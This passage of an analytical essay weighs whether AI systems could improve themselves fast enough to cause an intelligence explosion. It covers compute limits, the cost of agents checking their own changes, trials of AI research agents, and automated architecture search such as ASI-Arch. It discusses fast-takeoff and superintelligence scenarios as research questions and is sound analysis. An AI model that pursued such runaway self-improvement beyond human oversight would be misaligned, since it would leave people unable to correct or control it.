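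Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. The companies may also have bought more chips mainly because larger models worked better, in which case their purchases are weak evidence about whether chips can replace researchers.

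### Fewer or smaller experiments

Defenders of a fast takeoff reply that better researchers need less computing power because they can reject bad ideas without testing them, design experiments that give clearer results, and learn more from small models.

Prime Intellect's results support this reply. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared models after the same number of experiments, so their lead did not come only from running more experiments. Most models found similar ideas, but weaker ones dropped an idea after a single run or because of their own programming mistakes. Stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Kimi K3 also removed two features that had helped it set a record, because a later change had made them useless.

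Some agents also reduced the noise by comparing two programs from the same random starting point. They had found that runs from the same start differ much less than runs from different ones, so they could detect smaller improvements with the same amount of chip time. Others built small simulations of part of the training process before using more chip time.

Choosing better ideas can save a lot of computing, but the savings are limited. Autoresearch needed about 35 experiments for each useful change. An agent that always chose correctly would need only one, so the same chips would produce about 35 times as many useful changes, or about five doublings. Further gains would have to come from shorter experiments or larger improvements.

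Running smaller experiments has a similar limit. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousandth of full size, it can do a thousand times as many runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this raises the limit on research effort but doesn't remove it. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI would have to learn from smaller runs than the last. Existing evidence shows that better models make better use of experiments, but it doesn't show that this improvement can continue for many generations.

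### The cost of checking small changes

Checking can use the most resources even when nobody trains a model. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied agents that improved their notes, skills or scaffolds while their weights stayed fixed. The "tax" is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model reads and writes to improve the agent, including those it uses on changes it later rejects. The tax excludes the tokens the agent uses for its actual work.

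The agents worked through 105 software-project tasks and 89 command-line tasks, each with two different models. Three of the methods tested possible changes by rerunning the agent on recent tasks. These checks accounted for 74.8 to 93.6% of those methods' tax, which was 1.1 to 3.9 times the cost of the work.

Zhang and colleagues compared them with a very simple alternative. After every four tasks, the model read parts of its failed attempts and revised one short note of advice to itself. It adopted the new note without testing it.

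| Method | Checking as a share of the tax | Average success rate | Total tokens saved by using notes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 74.8% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| EvoSkill | 78.1% | 55.4% | 71.0% |
| RRSI | 93.6% | 54.9% | 68.2% |
| Simple notes | None | 59.2% | |
| No self-improvement | None | 54.5% | |

The notes raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points over no self-improvement, using only 3.6% more tokens. Their lead over methods that used even more tokens is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues tested only one ordering of the command-line tasks and did not repeat the runs. In one comparison, the notes beat Meta-Harness by a single task out of 89. The difference in token use is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

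The experiment may also be unfair to the methods that use the most tokens. An improvement that takes many tokens to find can be worth it over thousands of tasks, but these agents had at most 89 in which to use it. Zhang and colleagues also adapted EvoSkill to keep rechecking its old versions on new tasks, and on one set of tasks this used 2.7 times as many tokens as doing the tasks themselves. Token counts also overstate the financial cost, since most of the extra tokens were text that the model read, and providers usually charge less for that than for text it writes.

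Still, the figures count against the claim that verifiers remove errors cheaply. By Amdahl's law, if writing the proposals had been free, the cost of self-improvement would have fallen by only 6 to 25%. To save more than that, a better researcher would have to propose changes that needed fewer checks. Simple notes skip the checks altogether, which is reasonable when a bad note causes only a few failed tasks. Skipping them would be reckless for a change to a training procedure that might waste a run lasting months.

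### Measurable targets and open questions

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a target that a program could score. Several AI agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents could try a method, see how well the resulting model performed and try again. They improved on the results of people in a limited comparison, according to a survey of such trials by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

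Kirgis and colleagues ran their own trial without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables have changed. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8 with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. One got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

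The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with hardly any help. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them within ten hours when the results were poor. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the budget for running the model unspent.

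In their reviews, the agents identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised. Their internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better idea. This suggests a model can be better at recognizing weak research than at doing good research, although an internal reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

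The contrast with Anthropic's trial suggests that a score makes up for some missing judgement. An agent with a score quickly finds out when an approach isn't working, and a program picks the best result. But the two trials also differed in their problems, numbers of agents and standards of success, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of having a score. Even with a score, Prime Intellect's models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, so judgement still matters when the target is measurable.

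The trial is good evidence that these agents used their time badly, because they stopped early with work that they themselves had judged inadequate. But two rejected papers don't show that AI can't do open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They had also spent months on their own work, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Stronger models have appeared since the trial.

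Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. The speedrun suggests that the share might be smaller than researchers like to think, since ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. One contributor made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a new software library, but somebody first had to invent the method in that library. An AI that was good only at raising scores could exploit such inventions quickly but would then have to wait for more.

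## Whether a much simpler design for intelligence exists

A laboratory might replace the whole design of language models with a simpler one instead of making small improvements to it. That would help only if a much simpler design for intelligence exists.

### Three kinds of simplicity

A design can be simpler because it has a shorter program, needs less computation, or has fewer interacting parts, and a design that is simple in one of these ways may not be simple in the others. nanoGPT, the program that gave the speedrun its name, has about 600 lines of code, not counting standard software libraries, and a good programmer can read it in an afternoon. Using it to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 takes about four days on eight powerful chips. The resulting model has 124 million interacting weights that nobody can read, and a change to any of them may affect any answer.

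A design with fewer interacting parts would be easier to maintain, and one that needed less computation would let the same chips run more AI researchers or more experiments. A shorter program would not necessarily have fewer interacting parts or need less computation, although most arguments for a simple design are about program length.

Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting data that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the extreme case of a simple design. It bases its predictions on every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The definition fits on one line, and the method quickly learns any pattern that a computer can generate. But no computer can carry it out, because no program can determine for every program whether it will ever produce more output.

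### The size of the genome

The best-known argument for a short program starts from human DNA. The genome has about 3.2 billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter it takes up about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated that removing repeated sequences leaves only 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up in 2001.

The adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each one leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or 460 trillion bytes. That is nearly 600,000 times the size of the full genome (Kurzweil put the ratio at a million). The genome is therefore too small to list the connections and can only describe a procedure for growing them, which is at most 800 million bytes long.

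This is a good argument against the view that somebody would have to write out human intelligence rule by rule. The figure of 23 million bytes is less certain, because many repeated sequences are not exact copies, and their differences may matter. A genome also works only inside a cell, where chemistry folds proteins into shape without further instructions. An engineer might have to specify some of what chemistry does there.

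A more common objection is that development and experience supply the rest. Kurzweil accepted this, writing that much of the brain's early wiring is random and that the connections then organize themselves as the person encounters the world. If the eyes send the brain ten million bits a second, they send about 500 trillion bytes over twenty years of sixteen-hour days, which is roughly the size of the wiring diagram. Much of this information is repetitive, but experience could clearly provide a lot that the genome leaves out.

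An adult's abilities come from the genome together with two decades of experience, including a lot of teaching. This weakens the inference from a small genome to an AI that needs little computation or data. It doesn't weaken the argument for a short program, because a learning program is supposed to get most of its information from outside.

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, went further in 2017 and argued that intelligence can't be separated from its surroundings. He said that children raised in the wild could not later acquire human behaviour or language. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that evolved traits rely on whatever is always present. The brain's visual system needs light to develop properly, but this doesn't mean that light supplies most of the information needed for seeing. Children have nearly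 always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop alone. This fairly answers the argument from feral children, but leaves open how much of human intelligence comes from culture.

Even a very short program may be hard to find. A safe's six-digit code is short, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million guesses. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first simple brains to ours, so the genome is much better evidence that a compact design exists than that researchers will soon find it.

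The genome also doesn't settle whether the brain has few interacting parts. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, wrote that evolution had packed the brain with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics." Kurzweil himself described hundreds of brain regions, each with its own organization. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this view with the hypothesis that one general learning method accounts for most of the brain's abilities. It traces that hypothesis to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a simple and uniform structure. Experiments on ferrets give the hypothesis some support. When neuroscientists redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part developed responses to visual patterns. But evolution still had to supply the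 connections between regions and the drives that determine what an animal tries to learn.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the clearest case of researchers removing human knowledge from an AI and getting better performance.

| System | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, expert games and hand-made descriptions of positions | Beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
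| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Beat leading programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) |
| MuZero (2019) | Legal moves and results, but no rules for planning ahead | Matched AlphaZero at all three games and also excelled at Atari video games |

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves from about 30 million positions, and its makers gave it extra information such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero's only input was where the stones were, and it used one network instead of two. It started with random moves, learned by playing itself, and within three days could beat its predecessor every time. Yudkowsky emphasized that a much simpler architecture, starting from scratch, had surpassed the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations.

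The program became simpler, but learning still took a huge amount of play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, about 27 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate its practice games. Playing a match took less hardware than before, as AlphaGo Zero needed only 4 such chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee Sedol.

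In 2019 the programmer David Wu showed that a more complex method could need less computation. His Go program, KataGo, added several refinements to AlphaZero's method, including some specific to Go, and needed about fifty times less computation than comparable programs. Removing human knowledge can also add parts to a system. MuZero needed an extra learned component to predict the consequences of moves because its developers no longer supplied the rules.

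The rules of Go also determine exactly who won, and a program can check the result with almost no computation. This makes it much easier for a program to learn without human examples in Go than in AI research.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook those systems as computing became cheaper.

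Sutton's history is strong evidence that a short, general program can beat a long one full of human knowledge. However, his general methods won because they could use ever more computation, so we can infer little from it about how fast software could improve on fixed hardware. Sutton also thought the contents of minds were irreducibly complex, and that researchers should build methods that can discover this complexity. His lesson therefore supports using a simple learning program, but it gives no reason to expect the trained system to be simple.

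### Byrnes's undiscovered core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex more or less runs a single learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units that start with random connections. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same brain design let us develop farming, science and rockets, which resemble nothing our ancestors did on the savannah. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of how these units work, and none has led to a program that does what the cortex does.

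He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such an AI to human level, with a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. Once the new design did anything impressive, superintelligence might be 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that progress would be very fast even if research effort stayed the same.

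Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player but little more to make vastly superhuman. Critics such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano reply that engineers would use extra speed, size and copying to make up for the AI's weaknesses before it reached human level, so its progress would look gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. The cost of experiments is an obvious candidate, but they would be cheap if his guess about computation were right. Much of his case therefore depends on that guess, and researchers' estimates of how much computation the brain performs differ by several orders of magnitude.

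Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. To explain why nobody has found the core yet, he compares it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof may turn out to be elegant. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a simple idea must be easy to find. It also means that his scenario still involves recalcitrance, because discovery is very difficult until someone finds the core and very easy afterwards.

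He also predicted that language models would never be able to build a billion-dollar company without human help, although he didn't argue for this in the essay. Nothing has refuted the prediction so far, but language models have since taken on a growing share of AI research, which makes it harder to be confident about what they will never do.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program able to learn a very wide range of patterns must itself be complex. This theorem seems to rule out a simple core for intelligence.

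For any predictor, the proof constructs an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor gets wrong at every step. Each digit is the opposite of the one the predictor predicts from the digits before it. The program that produces this sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

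To state this exactly, let K(ω) be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates an infinite sequence ω, and let K(p) be the length of the shortest program for a predictor p. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. If p can learn every sequence for which K(ω) is at most n, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. To see why, take the sequence ω′ that the trick produces. Its program is at most c bits longer than the predictor, so K(ω′) < K(p) + c. Since p can't learn ω′, and p learns everything up to complexity n, K(ω′) must be greater than n. Combining the two gives the theorem. If c is 100 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity must be at least about 999,900 bits long.

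A million bits is only 125,000 bytes, and even Kurzweil's low estimate for the genome comes to 184 million bits. Under the theorem, a program of that length could learn every sequence of almost the same complexity. The theorem also limits only the program that does the learning. A language model acquires its knowledge from training data, so a short program can still produce a complex trained model.

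Another of Legg's results limits the theorem much further. He proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, for large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It picks the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces those digits, and predicts that program's next digit. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor, and an AI is unlikely to need to predict them.

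But the short predictor is useless in practice. After 100 digits it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 2 × 10^35 years. A useful learner has to find good predictions without such a search, and the theorem does not show how long such a program must be.

So Legg's theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but not one that can learn everything we are likely to encounter. Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity, which he estimated at around 1,000 bits, no formal system can prove that a particular predictor has this universal ability. He concluded that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

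### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning a vast number of separately useful facts, skills and methods, and that architecture matters much less. If he was right, no single discovery would make a huge difference. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about architecture could let an AI acquire its own content, as human brains do and chimpanzee brains mostly don't.

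Yudkowsky later counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because a better design had made a large body of human content unnecessary. Hanson replied that one game provides little evidence about the much wider range of abilities an AI would need.

Today's language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Nearly the same architecture learns law, chemistry and programming, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the models depend on trillions of words that people wrote, so content matters as much as Hanson thought, though learning it from text has proved far more effective than entering facts by hand.

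### What made language models more efficient

The history of language models gives a rough estimate of how much architecture has mattered. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by training small models with and without them. They could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings.

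| Change | Gain at 2023 levels of computing | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. The better balance between model size and training text came from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and this better balance together produced 88% of the doublings. This is the best evidence that one change of architecture can matter more than years of small refinements.

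But the size of the gain depended heavily on scale. The Transformer matched the LSTM with about 8 times less computing at a low standard of performance and 29 times less at a higher one, and the gap kept widening. At the small scale of these experiments, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only about a twentyfold gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern at the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose most effective innovations work best at large scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used nearly 31 million on faster chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

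Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called the extrapolation heroic because it extends results across five orders of magnitude of computing. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on Transformers. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much better than the evidence for the exact size of that advantage in 2023.

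Better training data may have mattered more than any recent change to the models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose makers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but people don't value that knowledge.

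Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by combining training methods published between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods only 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so a laboratory could improve its data without redesigning its model.

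This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they measured progress after the large change in architecture. Together, the two studies suggest that a rare new architecture can bring a very large gain, and that content provides most of the progress between such changes. But Patel and Han used small models and fairly easy tests. They warned that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that many improvements to the models were valuable because they made larger training runs possible.

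In an update to his essay, Byrnes replied that to the extent language models have improved through many small gains, this is because they rely heavily on data and computing. A brain-like design might not need such gains, but nobody can test this until someone builds one.

These findings also affect r, the returns to research effort. Ho now guesses that training becomes about ten times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. The earlier estimate of r for language models, 0.96, assumed threefold yearly growth. Tenfold growth means about twice as many doublings, which would raise r to about 2. But if much of the measured gain came from using the same few inventions in ever larger training runs, research produced less of that gain and r is lower. Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

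Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* holds that dependence on scale could plausibly be used to argue either for or against an intelligence explosion. The argument against is that a company with fixed hardware can't keep getting more out of old inventions by making its training runs larger. The argument for is that a company that already has a lot of hardware would gain a lot at once from a new scale-dependent invention. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, a company with 2023 levels of computing that was still using LSTMs could have made a 352-fold gain just by switching to early Transformers.

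### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases, including the power of nuclear weapons in 1945 and the speed of messages across the Atlantic after the first telegraph cable in 1858. It also found 53 that were smaller or less certain. Some of the ten had little to do with a new principle. The *Great Eastern* of 1858, for example, was far larger than any earlier ship mainly because someone decided to build one that size.

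Ten cases in several thousand years suggest that such jumps are rare, but they do not give a reliable rate, because AI Impacts looked mainly at trends where someone already suspected a jump. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), the economist François Lafond and the physicist Doyne Farmer studied a less selective set of 53 technologies and found that a steady exponential trend with random variation described the technologies' costs fairly well. Both results count against expecting a large jump in any particular year.

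They are weaker evidence about whether a much better design exists, because a new design can be a large advance without causing a sudden jump in performance. The Transformer appeared in 2017, and its advantage over the LSTM grew for years as companies trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this makes such inventions hard to recognize early.

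## Whether AI can find new paradigms

Even if a much better design for AI exists, an AI can use it to outpace recalcitrance only if it finds the design sooner than people would. Its chance of doing so depends partly on how much the new design differs from current ones.

### Tuning, components and paradigms

Tuning changes the settings of an existing design, as when an agent makes each training adjustment 10% larger. A new component changes what the design contains, as when researchers added residual connections to deep neural networks. A new paradigm replaces the general way of building the system.

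Machine translation is a clear example of a paradigm change. Until 2016, Google Translate split sentences into phrases, looked the phrases up in huge tables, and used statistics to choose and arrange the translations. Google then replaced this system with a neural network that learned to translate whole sentences, which it could not have produced by tuning the tables.

The Transformer falls between a new component and a new paradigm, because it was a new architecture but kept the general method of training a large network on data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training hundreds of times as efficient, so an AI could make a very large gain without finding a new paradigm.

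### Search among designs that people specified

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated the design of neural networks in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One network proposed designs for others, including the size of each layer's filters and which layers to connect. The researchers trained each proposed network to recognize small images and used its accuracy as a reward for the proposer. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 chips at once. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, only 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable human design.

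Later methods needed far less computing, but it was unclear how much the search contributed. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) by picking designs at random from the set of options that a leading method searched. Random choice gave an average error of 2.85% on the image test, compared with 2.76% for the leading method. People had specified the options so well that most of the designs were good, so a clever search could improve little on random choice.

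*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this human guidance. Its programs consisted of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying matrices. Each program started with three empty parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The system repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

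Even for some very simple tasks, only about one in a trillion random programs from this large space was acceptable. But the system eventually produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight should change. It then added refinements, and its best program told pairs of image types apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

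This is good evidence that blind search can find a paradigm, because nobody had told the system about neural networks. However, the paradigm had become popular among researchers in the 1980s, and Real and colleagues knew that a short program for it existed. They also chose small tasks on which a computer could test thousands of programs a second. In a search for a better way to train large language models, the tests would be much slower and a short answer might not exist.

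### A learning rule discovered by machine

DeepMind had a more practical success with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. A learning rule determines how the agent changes after each experience. Researchers have developed such rules by hand for decades, but Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a computer find one in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025).

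Their rule is itself a neural network. It receives a record of an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. To train the rule, Oh and colleagues used it to train many agents and kept adjusting its weights so that the agents earned more reward. Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning fixed in advance, so the rule could determine what was worth predicting.

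After training on 57 Atari games, the rule outperformed all existing rules on those games, including MuZero's. It also beat those rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its discovery. The ProcGen result is better evidence, since a rule could do well on the Atari games by being specially suited to them. The search used about 1,000 processor cores for less than three days, which is very little computation by the standards of language models.

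People had still supplied the framework, since the agents were neural networks trained in the usual way and some of their predictions were standard. The rule is therefore an important new component within that framework. It is also a set of weights that nobody can easily read, so it improves agents without making their design easier to understand. Games also give frequent, exact scores, which let a computer compare thousands of small changes to a rule, whereas an idea for training a leading language model may get only one full-scale test.

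### ASI-Arch

In 2025 a group in Shanghai had language models design parts of language models. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group's system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to DeepMind's Go program.

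In ordinary attention, the model compares each word with every earlier word, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so twice the text takes twice the computation. The starting point was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

For each experiment, ASI-Arch picked one of its ten best designs so far, and a language model wrote the code for a new version. The model could look up notes on about 100 research papers and the system's analyses of earlier results. Automated checks rejected proposals that were too similar to old ones or contained obvious mistakes. The system then trained a small model with 20 million weights and scored it on its loss, its test results and a language model's rating of the design.

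ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues scaled about 150 of them up to 340 million weights, and 105 achieved what they called state-of-the-art results. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The project used about 20,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

The best design scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet on average, nearly three times the 0.34-point advantage of Mamba2, a strong human design. But the absolute gain is small, and the new designs used more resources.

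| Design at 1.3 billion weights | Average score on 14 tests | Pieces of text processed per second in training | Peak memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 5,063 | 11.4 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 4,476 | 11.3 |
| ASI-Arch's five designs | 51.11% to 52.01% | 3,426 to 4,168 | 16.3 to 22.8 |

Xu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, but the new designs took 21 to 48% longer than DeltaNet to process it. DeltaNet might have closed some or all of the gap if it had trained for as long. So the comparison doesn't show that the new designs make software more efficient.

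The scores are also noisy. Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers built as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet. Two of the fourteen tests caused this drop, and Gated DeltaNet had the higher average on the other twelve. Because two tests can move the average that much, a gain of 0.97 points is weak evidence of a better design, particularly when it is the best of five. Across all five designs, the average gain was 0.77 points on tests used during the search and only 0.29 on six new ones.

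Xu and colleagues found that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concluded that more computing reliably leads to more discoveries. But they counted designs that passed a fixed standard, so later designs were not necessarily better than earlier ones. Recursive self-improvement requires each discovery to build on earlier ones.

Some evidence suggests that the designs contained transferable ideas. When ASI-Arch turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other types of model, the selected versions gained 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. The team also ran a shorter version of the search twice from start to finish with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the two runs improved at nearly the same rate. These reruns make it less likely that the search succeeded by luck, but the same team ran them, and they don't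 test whether the finished designs would be useful in a leading model.

### How original the designs were

Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from.

| Source of ideas | All designs | The best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Human research papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| ASI-Arch's earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

A language model's opinion of where an idea came from isn't very reliable, but the pattern is plausible. The best designs mostly combined well-known parts, such as gates that control how much information passes through. Xu and colleagues consider this reliance on known methods sensible in such a specialized field. It probably is sensible for improving DeltaNet, but it makes ASI-Arch weak evidence that AI can find a new paradigm.

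The best designs were also more complicated than DeltaNet. They typically sent information along several extra paths and used learned gates to set how much each path contributed. The argument from simpler designs depends on the opposite result. An automated search that can always add another path may make designs harder to maintain even as their scores improve.

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a more general reason to doubt that language models will be original. They compare the models to traditional singers of epics, who recombined stock characters and situations in every performance instead of memorizing thousands of lines. In their view, a language model does something similar with a vast store of written human knowledge.

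But recombination can produce important discoveries. As Farrell and Shalizi themselves point out, a mathematician can reach a new idea by combining insights from distant fields. Most of the Transformer's main parts, including attention and residual connections, already existed in 2017. Its inventors' boldest step was to remove the part that read text one word at a time, which most researchers had considered essential. A model that had read all the relevant papers could in principle have combined the same parts, though a tendency to stay close to those papers would have made it less likely to remove the one that read word by word.

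### Where OpenAI's recent ideas came from

The most direct evidence about where the ideas behind leading models come from is in OpenAI's November 2026 report. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the company asked researchers to say who had come up with the core ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text) credited people with every core idea they identified. AI models had helped to implement the ideas.

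Their answers differed for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

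This change is small, and researchers reported it about their own work. They may overstate their own contribution, and credit is hard to divide when an idea develops over a long conversation. The accounts don't describe the ideas, so outsiders can't tell whether Codex suggested a setting, a component or something more fundamental. The difference between the two models could also reflect which researchers answered.

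Such accounts are also out of date by the time they appear. Researchers have to settle on a model's core ideas well before its release, so many of the ideas in GPT-6 Astra must date from when agents were weaker. Agents could therefore be contributing a larger share of ideas today than the report suggests.

An AI can be useful to researchers without having important ideas. In another poll in the report, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, Infobae reports. But some complained that agents lacked "research taste", or good judgement about what to investigate. In September, OpenAI had likewise written that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. One pretraining researcher, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, thought he was better than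 the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

### Why a better paradigm can look worse

An AI with good judgement might still reject a new paradigm, because a new design usually competes with one that people have refined for years. Suppose the basic version of a new design is twice as efficient as the basic version of the old one, but engineers have since made the old one six times as efficient. In a direct comparison, the new design would be only a third as efficient as the old one, and nobody knows beforehand whether refining it would close the gap.

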